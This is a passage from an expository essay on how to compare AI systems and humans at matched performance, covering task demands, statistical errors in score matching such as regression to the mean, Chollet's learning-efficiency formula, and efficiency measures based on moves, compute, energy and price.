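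Examples don't always remove the difference between models and people. Lampinen cites later work by Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) on whether models can infer that a kind of thing has the properties of its broader category. A few examples helped there too, but the benefit varied between models, which remained less robust than people.

The answer format can also affect some systems more than others. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) use "auxiliary task demands" to mean difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, a model may assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, yet fail when asked which is grammatical, because it also has to understand the question and answer with "1" or "2".

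Hu and Frank gave 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, two versions of a test for each of four abilities, one more demanding than the other. The difference in performance between the versions was generally larger for smaller models. This trend was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not for problems with a tempting wrong answer, and the Pythia models mostly didn't follow it. When Hu and Frank tested one model at ten stages of its training, its abilities also appeared earlier on the less demanding versions.

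Guessing may explain part of this. On the analogy test, the model chose between given answers in the less demanding version and had to produce its own in the more demanding one. A model that knows nothing gets some of the choices right by guessing but almost none of the free answers, so it shows a gap without any hidden ability. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing yields 50% in both versions, but its trend was only just significant (p = 0.046).

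Later results confirm that task demands can hide ability, as they did for the Llama base model whose score rose from 0.6% to 40.5%. These results don't settle whether small models are always affected most. Very capable models can be affected too. On ARC-AGI-3, the software that didn't preserve GPT-6 Astra's reasoning hid some of the model's ability. Giving every system the same prompt and answer format therefore isn't enough to make their conditions equal.

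### Equal conditions or varied conditions

Psychologists who study animals have long faced the same problem. In *The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (1975), Bitterman describes rats that ran a maze for either bran mash, which they preferred, or sunflower seeds. Rats that were switched from mash to seeds then did worse than rats that had received seeds all along. Goldfish that were switched from 40 worms to four showed no similar effect. The two species may learn differently, but perhaps the goldfish weren't hungry enough for the smaller reward to matter.

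Researchers can't be sure they have made a goldfish and a rat equally hungry, because nobody knows when a goldfish is as hungry as a rat. A day without food may affect the two animals very differently. Bitterman's alternative was systematic variation, which means testing the goldfish at many levels of hunger and with many sizes of reward. If the effect never appears, hunger and reward size are unlikely to explain the difference. If it appears at some level, the species may not differ in the way they seemed to.

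This method can require testing many conditions. Five levels each of hunger, reward and time between trials make 125 combinations, and the effect might still appear under a condition nobody tried. The method is still in use, though, and Abramson (2023), in *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology*, teaches it as a way to evaluate competing explanations.

AI researchers can equalise conditions more exactly than animal psychologists can, because they can give two models identical training data. But identical data may not be equally useful to both models, just as a day without food may not make two species equally hungry. It therefore makes sense to also test each system with several prompts and amounts of practice. If one system leads under all of them, unequal preparation probably doesn't explain its lead.

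Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave models the same amount of practice before testing them. Without fine-tuning, older models began to beat guessing on MMLU only at about 10²² units of training computation. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly one-seventeenth as much. An evaluator who tested models only before this practice would have a very different idea of how large a model has to be to do well on MMLU from one who tested them only after it.

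### Potential and present capability

The main objection to train-before-test is that it changes the systems being compared. Wang and Heckel raised the score of a small Gemma model on medical diagnosis from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. They describe this as revealing a capability that the original test had underestimated, but a hospital that installed the original model would not get the improvement.

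Zhang and colleagues accept this distinction. They say their method measures a model's potential, meaning what it can achieve after adaptation, and that ordinary testing is still the right way to find out whether a model is ready for use. Potential matters most to someone choosing a model to train further. It also matters for judging the risks of openly released models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it. For a closed product that users can't retrain, current performance with good instructions is usually more relevant.

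The meaning of the new score also depends on how much the preparation teaches. Two example sentences can hardly teach a model English grammar, so if they remove most of its avoidable errors, the model probably had the ability already. Hundreds of thousands of solved mathematics problems can teach a lot of mathematics, so a high score after that much training shows that the model can learn the skill but doesn't show that it had the skill before.

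Measuring potential may still be better for a public ranking, because it gives developers less reason to train for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) treats benchmarks as a game between developers. It proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, so some developer would always gain by changing strategy. If the evaluator tunes every model before testing it, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and the models are ranked by their underlying quality. LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard, already ranks models this way.

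When comparing systems at matched performance, it is best to report their scores both before and after preparation. Two systems that tie before the same training but not after it are matched in current performance but not in potential. Anyone comparing systems' costs or inner workings therefore has to say whether they matched current performance or potential.

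## How systems are brought to the same score, and the errors this introduces

Even equally prepared systems rarely get equal scores, so researchers who want to compare them at matched performance usually have to match the scores themselves. Psychologists and neuroscientists have done this with people for decades, and most of what is known about the errors this introduces comes from their work.

### Four ways to match

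One way is to adjust the difficulty of the tasks until each system reaches the same performance threshold. Many experiments do this with a staircase procedure. For a threshold of 80%, the next task could be one step harder after each success and four steps easier after each failure. At the difficulty where a system succeeds 80% of the time, it has four successes for every failure, so the steps cancel out and the difficulty settles around there. METR's time horizons use the same principle, but with a curve fitted to results on a fixed set of tasks. The drawback of matching by difficulty is that the systems are compared on different tasks, and this may be why they seem to work differently.

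Researchers can also match checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They score each system's checkpoints, choose one from each system with equal scores, and note how much training each had received. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) used a similar method with 20 pairs of neural networks. The networks in each pair had different training histories and then received the same further training. In 16 pairs, the two networks' accuracy met a preset matching criterion within 10,000 updates. At that point, the two networks still gave different answers on about 3% of examples, and their internal representations differed.

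A third option is to change the computing or time budget. Researchers test each system at several budgets to find the one at which it reaches the common score. If system A gets 80% with four minutes per question and system B gets 80% with one minute, they compare the systems at those budgets. Changing the budget can change scores a lot, as extra reasoning effort did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But some systems level off below the target score whatever the budget, and a system on a very small budget may not behave like the version people use.

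Finally, researchers can leave the scores unequal and fit a trend across many systems, relating their scores on the reference tasks to some other measure. They then calculate how far each system is from the trend. If systems that score 80% on the reference tasks typically score 60% on a new test, one of those systems that scores 68% on the new test is 8 points above the trend. Effective robustness is one such difference.

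Miller and Chapman (2001), in *Misunderstanding Analysis of Covariance*, describe a method that the statisticians Fleiss and Tanur proposed for schizophrenia research. To find out whether patients interpret proverbs more literally than their verbal IQ would predict, a researcher tests many groups of people without schizophrenia, fits a line to the group averages, and checks whether the patients fall far from the line. Miller and Chapman object that this requires many groups, and that the patients may fall far from the line only because they were left out when it was fitted. Depressed patients might have looked unusual too if they had been left out instead. AI researchers can check for this by leaving out each family of models in turn and refitting the line. They also need comparison systems that cover the full range of scores, since a line fitted to models scoring between 20% and 60% is a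 poor guide to how a model scoring 80% should behave.

### Why brain researchers match performance

Neuroscientists who study consciousness compare brain activity when people report seeing something with activity when they don't. But people usually also identify an image more accurately when they are aware of it, so any extra brain activity might come from processing the image better rather than from awareness. If accuracy is the same in both conditions, this explanation is much less likely.

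Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, separated task performance from reported awareness. They briefly showed people a shape, followed by a second shape, called a mask, that made the first harder to see. By varying the delay before the mask, they found two delays at which people identified the first shape equally well but reported seeing it more often at one delay than at the other. Brain scans showed more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex at the delay where people reported seeing the shape more often.

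According to Morales, Chiang and Lau (2015), in *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, the difference in reports was only about 10% of trials. It may also depend on how the researchers measured accuracy. When Balsdon and Azzopardi repeated the experiment in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, the effect disappeared once they used a forced choice between two alternatives, which removes the influence of response bias (a tendency to favour one answer). They concluded that bias explained the whole effect. However, *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists a 2016 study by Maniscalco and Lau as a success. Both results can be right if the effect is repeatable with the original kind of measurement but not with a bias-free one. The answer format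 can likewise determine whether two AI systems get the same score.

*Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms* (Noorman, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used a staircase to settle a question an earlier study left open. People can miss an image because a mask makes it hard to see or because their attention is elsewhere. The earlier study trained a classifier to detect from brain recordings whether someone was looking at an illusory triangle. The classifier worked when people were distracted but not when the image was masked. But masking had also reduced people's accuracy to chance, so the difference might only have reflected their poor performance.

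Noorman and colleagues adjusted the contrast of the mask until 30 participants did about as well with masking as with distraction. The match was reasonably good but not proven to be exact: the accuracy results were about four times as likely if accuracy was equal as if it wasn't. Between 200 and 250 milliseconds after the image appeared, masking damaged the brain signal for the triangle more than distraction did. Between 375 and 475 milliseconds, there was no significant difference. So the two conditions affected processing differently, even though accuracy was about equal.

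Matching can be harder after the experiment is over. Researchers can compare only the trials that people got right, so that accuracy is 100% in both conditions, but some right answers are lucky guesses. Lamy and colleagues tried to remove these from trials in which people chose among four positions and reported seeing nothing. Suppose people are wrong in 60% of such trials. A guess among four options is wrong three times as often as it is right, so lucky guesses should make up another 20% of trials, or half of the 40% that people got right. Lamy and colleagues assumed that brain activity is the same for lucky guesses as for wrong answers, and subtracted the guesses' share from the activity on correct trials.

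Morales and colleagues object that this correction treats perception as all or nothing, when a weak signal can make a right answer more likely without guaranteeing it. They point out that Lamy's participants sometimes reported seeing the target and still got its position wrong, which shouldn't happen if seeing it means having processed it successfully. In simulations, the correction removed only part of the effect of performance. The same problem arises if researchers compare two AI systems only on questions that both answered correctly. Both score perfectly on those questions, but one may have been nearly certain of its answers, and the other may have got many of them through partial knowledge and luck.

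### Differences that come from the tests

Matched comparisons often take two systems that tie on one test and compare their scores on another. A gap on the second test may appear because that test is better at detecting a difference that already existed but that the first test did not detect. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that the systems differ in what the second test specifically measures.

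The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman identified this mistake in research on schizophrenia. People with schizophrenia tend to do worse than others on almost every task, so researchers looked for tasks on which they did *especially* badly. The Chapmans' *This Week's Citation Classic* (1984), a short account of their 1973 book, explains that a general deficit can easily look like a specific one, because it produces the largest gaps on tests with high reliability and widely spread scores, which tend to be tests of middling difficulty. They report that this mistake accounted for a surprisingly large number of findings.

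Under the logistic formula used for Epoch's capability scale, this effect can be large. Suppose two groups differ by one unit of ability and take two tests, both with a slope of 1. On a test whose difficulty is halfway between the groups' abilities, they score 62% and 38%, a gap of 24 points. On a test three units easier, they score 97% and 92%, a gap of 5 points. A researcher who used a reasoning test of middling difficulty and an easy reading test might wrongly conclude that the weaker group has a particular problem with reasoning.

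Two AI systems with nearly equal scores on one test can still score quite differently on another. If they differ in ability by a tenth of a unit and score near 50%, they will be about 2.5 points apart on a test with a slope of 1, which many researchers would call a tie. On a test with a slope of 4, they would be about 10 points apart.

Chapman and Chapman recommend using tests with the same reliability and difficulty. Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, give the same advice for any comparison between an experimental task and a control task. It is less clear how to measure a test's discriminating power, meaning its ability to detect real differences. The Chapmans suggested using the variance of the true scores, but *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* questions that measure. For AI systems, a practical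 check is to run a range of other models on both tests and compare how widely their scores spread.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose a researcher compares two families of models whose average true scores (scores without random error) are 60 and 70. If the researcher picks a model that scored 65 from each family, the two models are probably not equally good.

A model from the weaker family that scores 65 is above its family's average. Part of the reason may be that it really is better than its relatives, and part may be that it got lucky on this test. A model from the stronger family that scores 65 is below its family's average and was more likely unlucky. How much of the difference is due to luck depends on the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models. The best estimate of a true score is

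expected true score = family mean + reliability × (observed score − family mean)

With a reliability of 0.8, this gives 60 + 0.8 × 5 = 64 for the weaker family's model and 70 − 0.8 × 5 = 66 for the stronger family's. The models should therefore score about 2 points apart on a second, equally hard test. This gap would appear even if the second test measured exactly the same ability as the first, so it is not by itself evidence that the stronger family is better at new tasks.

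The expected gap is the difference between the family means multiplied by one minus the reliability. A reliability of 0.95 would reduce it to half a point, and one of 0.5 would increase it to 5 points. Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. If luck typically shifts scores by 2 points and true scores vary by about 10 points, the reliability is 0.96. If a family's true scores vary by only 2 points, the reliability on the same test is 0.5. The calculation uses the reliability within one family, which may therefore be much lower than the benchmark's reliability across models of very different sizes.

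Thorndike warned psychologists about this in 1942 in *Regression Fallacies in the Matched Groups Experiment*. Miller and Chapman illustrate it with a puzzle from the statistician Frederic Lord. Boys at a school weigh more than girls on average, and neither group's average weight changes over the year. But among boys and girls who weighed the same at the start, the boys will tend to gain weight and the girls to lose it, because each will move towards their own group's average. This difference does not show that the school's food affects boys and girls differently.

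The effect can also occur with a single AI system. *Regression Effects* describes a researcher who tests a program on 100 problems, modifies it, and then retests it only on the ten lowest-scoring problems. If luck contributed to those low scores, they will probably improve even if the modification did nothing.

Matching checkpoints creates a similar problem if the researcher takes the first one to reach the target score. Suppose system A improves slowly, and its last three checkpoints before 80% have true scores of 77%, 78% and 79%. If each answers a fresh set of 500 questions, there is about a 45% chance that at least one will score 80% or more by luck. System B goes straight from 70% to 80% between checkpoints, so the researcher is very unlikely to pick its 70% checkpoint by mistake. The checkpoint selected for A will therefore tend to be a little worse than its score suggests.

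### Unrepresentative pairs

Even if the scores contained no luck, the matched systems might not be typical. In the example with means of 60 and 70, suppose each family's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. Only about one in six models in the weaker family scores 65 or more, and only about one in six in the stronger family scores 65 or less. Matching at 65 therefore compares unusually good members of one family with unusually bad members of the other, and the result may not hold for the rest.

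Systems matched on score may also differ more in other ways than randomly chosen systems would. Breaugh and Arnold (2007) call this "systematic unmatching" in *Controlling Nuisance Variables by Using a Matched-Groups Design*, and use simulations to show how it and regression to different means can mislead researchers. They build partly on Paul Meehl's chapter on the problem in Radner and Winokur's *Analyses of Theories and Methods of Physics and Psychology* (1970).

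If a small AI model matches a large one, something must have made up for its size. Llama 3 8B, which closely matched Llama 2 70B, has about a ninth as many parameters but trained on several times as much text. If a researcher finds that the two models work differently inside, the equal scores don't help to decide whether the cause is their size, the amount of text or some other change between generations.

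Some systems may have no match. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, four of the 20 pairs didn't meet the matching criterion in time. The difference between internal representations averaged 0.139 in the 16 matched pairs and 0.153 in all 20 pairs at the end of the shared training. The second average may be higher because the excluded pairs differed more, but the two averages also come from different points in training.

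The networks in that study averaged about 98.5% accuracy, a level at which matching is less informative. On the logistic scale, a one-point difference in scores near 98% corresponds to about 13 times as large a difference in capability as one near 50%. A rule that counts scores within one point as matched is therefore much looser near the top of the scale than in the middle. The paired networks differed by 0.25 points on average, which is about a sixth of their average error rate.

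### Matching on something the trait causes

Another error can occur even when researchers know every true score exactly. Miller and Chapman argue that it makes no sense to ask whether younger and older children would differ in weight if they didn't differ in height, because growing taller is part of growing older. They also quote an example in which the Himalayas and the Catskills have the same average height after an adjustment for air pressure. Air pressure depends on height, so the adjustment removes the difference that someone wanted to measure.

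Matching models by score can hide the benefit of a new training method. Suppose the method improves reasoning, which raises both a model's test score and its performance on unfamiliar tasks. A model trained the old way would have to be larger or train for longer to reach the same score. The two models might then do equally well on unfamiliar tasks, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the new method doesn't help with them, when the other model's extra size or training has made up for the difference.

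Matching can also make two unrelated abilities appear related. Suppose a system's score is the number of questions it solves by reasoning plus the number it has memorised, and that the two are unrelated across all systems. Among systems that score 80 out of 100, one that solves 50 by reasoning must have memorised 30, and one that solves 30 by reasoning must have memorised 50. A researcher who looks only at these systems will find that better reasoners have memorised less. Statisticians call a variable with two such causes a collider, and *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* discusses selecting on a collider among other mistakes.

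Miller and Chapman conclude that when groups really differ on the matched variable, no statistical method can show how they would compare if they didn't. They accept some exceptions, such as differences that arose by chance. Schwarz (2025) notes in *The Ancova model for comparing two groups* that researchers still dispute whether analysis of covariance, the usual method of adjustment, requires groups to have the same average on the matched variable.

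Whether matching scores is the right approach depends on the question. Someone who has to choose between two systems that both score 80% can reasonably ask which does better on new tasks, without needing to know why. Someone who wants to know what a training method does needs a different experiment. AI researchers can often run one, at least with small models, by training several models that differ only in that method and comparing them without matching their scores. Psychologists can't assign people to have schizophrenia, so they have had to rely heavily on matching.

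### Reducing the errors

The simplest protection against regression to the mean is a second, independent test of the same ability. In the example of the two families, the models that tied at 65 would score about 64 and 66 on the second test, which would reveal the mismatch. Matching models on their average over both tests would also help, raising the reliability from 0.8 to about 0.89 and reducing the expected gap from 2 points to 1.1.

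Another option is to correct the scores before matching. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* gives a formula like the one used above, which moves each score towards its group's average. To get two models with an expected true score of 65, a researcher would pair a 66.25 from the weaker family with a 63.75 from the stronger one. *Using analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) with fallible covariates* (2011) recommends errors-in-variables models, which build the unreliability of the scores into the statistical adjustment, and found them more accurate than the alternatives it tested. Both approaches need a good estimate of reliability, and the first also needs a good estimate of each family's average. These estimates are hard to get for a family with only four or five models.

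Comparing systems at several levels of performance, such as 40%, 60% and 80%, helps reveal other errors. If a difference appears at 60% but vanishes at 95%, a ceiling effect is a likely explanation. Vision researchers compare whole curves of performance against difficulty. *Windows to the soul* explains that a shallow curve can indicate inconsistent performance, which makes the estimated threshold unreliable. *The Perfect Match!*, a tutorial on research with children who have neurodevelopmental conditions, lists developmental trajectories as one way to analyse group differences. But comparing at several levels won't reveal regression to the mean. In the example with two families, the expected gap is 2 points whichever score the researcher matches on, so the results would look consistent despite the error.

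Researchers should also report how much the groups overlap, including how many systems had no match. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* describes being able to check the overlap directly as an advantage of matching over other adjustments. Readers can better judge how far a result applies if, for example, they know that only the best sixth of one family and the worst sixth of the other were eligible for matching.

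The last precaution is to repeat the comparison over several training runs. Two networks with the same design will differ somewhat because they started from different random values, so a difference between two single networks may have nothing to do with their designs. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things* (2020) compared 200 image classifiers with 62 layers and 200 with 14 wider layers. Average accuracy was about 94% for both designs, with no statistically detectable difference. But the share of networks that classified a given image correctly differed much more between 100 deep and 100 wide networks than between two groups of 100 networks with the same design, so chance differences between runs can't explain the result. Nobody can afford to train a frontier model 200 times, and comparisons of such models usually use only one training run of each.

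## Comparing what each system needed to reach the same skill level

Once two systems have the same score, researchers can compare what each one needed to reach it, such as practice, computing time or money. The best-known case for this kind of comparison is Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which argues that skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well must have a general ability to learn, since nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program can beat that person without being able to learn anything else.

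### Conditions for a fair comparison

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. To compare two systems fairly, the evaluator needs tasks that both can learn and a level of skill that both can reach, because comparing efficiency makes little sense when the systems end up at very different levels. The systems should also have similar priors, meaning what they know about the tasks before training. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience, on average, to reach the chosen level.

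Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, because nobody can fully measure what a system knows in advance. In principle, his formula could handle different priors, since it measures priors and experience in the same unit and adds them together. For comparisons with humans, he wants tasks that require only the knowledge people seem to be born with. He takes his list of this knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. The list covers objects and how they move, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry.

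Evaluators shouldn't equalise learning strategies, since these are part of what the test is meant to measure. Chollet admits that the line between knowledge and strategy is subjective. For example, the brain's navigation mechanism could count as either.

### The formula

Chollet's formula for the intelligence of a system is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

The sum covers every course of training C that brings the system to the required skill, and p(C) is the probability of that course. The other terms are:

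- ω, the task value, is how much the evaluator cares about skill at the task. It also makes tasks with different scoring rules comparable.
- θ, the threshold, is the level of skill at which the task counts as solved.
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is how far the test goes beyond what the training examples required.
- P, the priors, is the relevant information the system starts with.
- E, the experience, is the relevant information the system receives during training.

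GD, P and E are all fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task at the threshold. If that program is 1,000 bits long, and someone who has the untrained system needs only 800 more bits to write it, the system's priors (P) are 0.2. If training supplies another 300 bits of relevant information, the system's experience (E) is 0.3.

Only information that is new to the learner counts as experience. If a fast learner takes in everything it needs from the first 10 lessons of a 100-lesson course, the other 90 add nothing to its experience. All 100 count for a slow learner that needs every lesson.

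Generalisation difficulty starts from the shortest program that would have done perfectly on the training examples. GD is the number of bits needed to turn this program into one that passes the test, with the untrained system's help, divided by the length of the solution. (Chollet's verbal definition calls it the share of the solution that these starting points "explain", but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.)

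He illustrates the idea with points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit both is that every point above zero is true. The test point, −0.1, is labelled "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. If the short rule had also worked on the test point, the generalisation difficulty would have been zero.

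This example compares systems A and B on a single task. Both always reach the threshold, ω and θ are both 1, and the difficulty is 0.6.

| | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.0 |

A scores higher than B because it started with much less knowledge. Judged on experience alone, B would be the better learner because it needed only a third as much. If A reached the threshold in only half of its training runs, its score would fall to 0.6.

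Using a difficulty of 0.6 for both systems is a simplification that favours B. Difficulty excludes whatever the system had at the start, so it can't exceed 1 minus the priors. B's priors are 0.5, so its difficulty is at most 0.5 and its score at most 0.83. Built-in knowledge therefore lowers a system's score both by raising the denominator and by limiting the numerator.

### Objections to the definition

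Chollet's formula has the same two problems as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Nobody can compute difficulty, priors or experience exactly, and their values depend on the choice of reference machine. Chollet suggests using a computable approximation, and says that he isn't offering the "one true" definition. He thinks the formula is useful mainly as a guide for evaluators, who should state the priors a test assumes, limit practice, and discard tests that require no generalisation. This defence is reasonable, but it means that tests based on his ideas follow the conditions for fairness without anyone calculating the formula.

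The threshold is also a choice, and changing it can reverse the result. Suppose system A reaches 60% after 50 examples and 90% after 5,000, while system B reaches 60% after 200 and 90% after 1,000. A needs a quarter as many examples as B to reach 60%, but five times as many to reach 90%. Chollet calls the threshold subjective, but prefers it to measuring each system at its own maximum because, in practice, people usually want good enough performance for the fewest resources. He also gives a formula for measuring each system at its maximum, but two systems' maximums may differ too much to meet his conditions for a fair comparison. It seems better to fix several thresholds and report the efficiency at each.

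A third complaint is that a system that starts out skilled scores badly. A program that already solves a task perfectly has nothing left to generalise, so it scores zero. Chollet intends this, since he regards a chess program as only a product of its programmers' intelligence. He accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the system to do the task. A low score on his measure is therefore no reason to avoid a system that already does the job, and it doesn't show that the system lacks ability in the latent sense.

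### Counting moves

Chollet's 2019 benchmark limited experience by giving about three worked examples per puzzle. He had advised against tasks for which developers can generate new data at will, but frontier models later seem to have had extensive practice on similar puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 instead counts moves. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls this the first formal measure of learning efficiency in the ARC-AGI series.

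ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* calls the score Relative Human Action Efficiency. It depends on how many moves a system makes and how many levels it completes. The move count includes only inputs that affect the game, which excludes reasoning steps, tool calls and retries. In the benchmark's preview, ARC Prize compared only the first runs of people and AI systems at each game, because a player who has seen a game before may remember the solution.

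According to the news site The Decoder, the human reference at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, not the median player. If the second-best player took 10 moves and the median player took 14, an AI system that took 20 would have scored 25% under the old rule and would score 49% under the new, median-based one, even though it learned no faster.

With the software that preserves its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scores nearly perfectly, but comparing its efficiency with people's requires move counts. ARC Prize reports that at maximum effort it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. But it found that once a frontier model works out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Move counts may therefore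 do little to distinguish models that can all work out the rules.

In Chollet's terms, moves are only a rough measure of experience, because a wasted move counts as much as an informative one and everything a player learned before the game is left out. The games are supposed to require only Core Knowledge, but a model that has read about thousands of games may still have useful priors that most people lack. It can also save moves by reasoning for longer, without a scoring penalty. Astra's result is strong evidence that it can learn a new game from little interaction, but weaker evidence that it turns total information into skill more efficiently than a person does.

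### Counting computing time for experiments

Computing time for experiments is often the scarce resource in AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently 20 AI models and 24 human experts used it on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The models and experts proposed experiments and interpreted the results, but wrote no code. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran every experiment and was not told whether a person or a model had proposed it. Differences in the results should therefore come from the choice of experiments rather than programming skill.

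Each attempt could use one H100, a widely used AI chip, for 40 hours. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker one's final score. If the expert finishes with a score that the model first reached after 20 hours, the model's "compute multiplier" is 40/20, or 2. The human reference for each task is the best expert attempt.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore trust the trend more than any single model's figure. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before that.

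The models' final scores, measured relative to the expert's, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. This is probably partly because extra computing time has diminishing returns. If each doubling of computing time adds only 0.1 to a score, a model that is twice as efficient finishes only 0.1 higher, so a large difference in efficiency can look small under a fixed budget. The efficiency figure is more useful to anyone short of chips, while the final scores are more useful to someone who just wants the best result after 40 hours.

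The multiplier is a somewhat odd measure of efficiency because it counts all 40 hours for the weaker attempt, even if that attempt reached its final score earlier. If an expert reached their best score after 25 hours and never improved on it, a model that matched it after 20 would get a multiplier of 2 instead of 1.25. This is defensible, since the expert had 15 more hours and couldn't improve. The method also can't distinguish between very weak models, because every attempt that ends below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier on that task. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this problem by comparing older models with GPT-4 and then converting the results to the human scale, much as Epoch AI links benchmarks through models tested on both.

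The fixed coding agent doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did its own coding and 0.84 when it only proposed experiments. The clear scoring rules may matter more. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function and the validation data on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the scoring function, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with experts who also lacked it.

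As in ARC-AGI-3, thinking is not counted. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with chip time, although the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement. The total cost per run rose by 53%. A model that does less experimenting may therefore just be thinking more, so a comparison should report both experiments and thinking.

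### Computation and energy

Chollet distinguishes between the computation a system uses to acquire a skill and the computation it uses to apply it. One system can use less for the first while another uses less for the second. If system A takes 1,000 units of computation to train and 1 per question, and system B takes 100 to train and 2 per question, B uses less computation in total for fewer than 900 questions and A uses less for more than 900.

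The amount of computation a system needs for a given result doesn't show how much of that computation is due to the model. In the ARC-AGI-3 tests, ARC Prize compared two kinds of supporting software for GPT-6 Astra on 167 combinations of game and effort level that the model solved with both. With the software that preserved its reasoning, the model used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and finished about 3.7 times as fast. The model and the outcome were the same, so the difference came from not having to redo earlier work.

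Energy depends on the hardware as well. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, proposes dividing a system's power use by its performance, where performance is a weighted sum of its results on a set of tasks. The energy behind that power has three factors:

energy = N × F × c

N is the minimum number of operations that irreversibly erase a bit, F is the hardware's overhead, and c is the least energy physically needed to erase one bit. In Perrier's illustration, the same neural network runs on an ordinary processor, a graphics chip, and a neuromorphic chip, which imitates neurons and updates only the active ones. All three produce the same answers, but F is much larger on the ordinary processor, mostly because it moves data in and out of memory often. The example is theoretical, but it shows that comparing two systems' energy use provides evidence about their models only if both run on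 the same hardware.

Comparing the power use of systems with equal scores requires giving them the same amount of time. A system that draws 100 watts for ten hours uses less power than one that draws 500 watts for one hour, but it consumes twice as much energy. Energy per completed task is easier to interpret than power.

Energy use allows a rough comparison with people. ARC Prize assumes that a brain runs on 20 watts, so a 90-minute session of about nine games uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours, or 0.6 cents' worth of electricity. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 per session, plus $5 for each completed game. The session fee alone was about 19,000 times the cost of the energy, because it mostly paid for people's time and willingness to take part.

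### Price at a fixed score

Price is the easiest resource to look up for commercial models, and the price of a given level of performance is falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 per question with a version of OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

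Estimates vary widely with the benchmark and the chosen score. Roodman and Bye found declines of 7- to 10-fold per year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found declines of 9- to 900-fold per year, depending on the performance milestone. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold per year for frontier models. It also cites Erol and colleagues, who found that the cost of a correct solution fell 24.5-fold per year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

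These figures are useful to anyone who buys AI services, but they are weak evidence about what goes on inside the models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the decline to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Suppose two models reach the same score with the same amount of computation per question. The first runs on older chips, which costs its developer 4 cents per question, and the developer charges 10. The second runs on newer chips, which costs its developer 2 cents, and the developer charges 2. The second model's price is a fifth of the first's even though the two models are equally efficient.

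Price cuts also suggest that profit margins matter. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls by 66% per quarter at first, but by only 32% per quarter two years later. One explanation they offer is that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, part of the early drop comes from shrinking margins rather than improvements in any model.

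TasteVal shows that price and other measures can give very different results for the same runs. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, but its average run cost $282 versus $9,123 for an expert's run, a 32-fold difference. Most of that gap must come from salaries, which Jaffe and Sherburn set at $119 an hour. In preliminary tests, they cut the cost of the model that proposed experiments about fivefold by making better use of stored prompts, with no measured change in performance.

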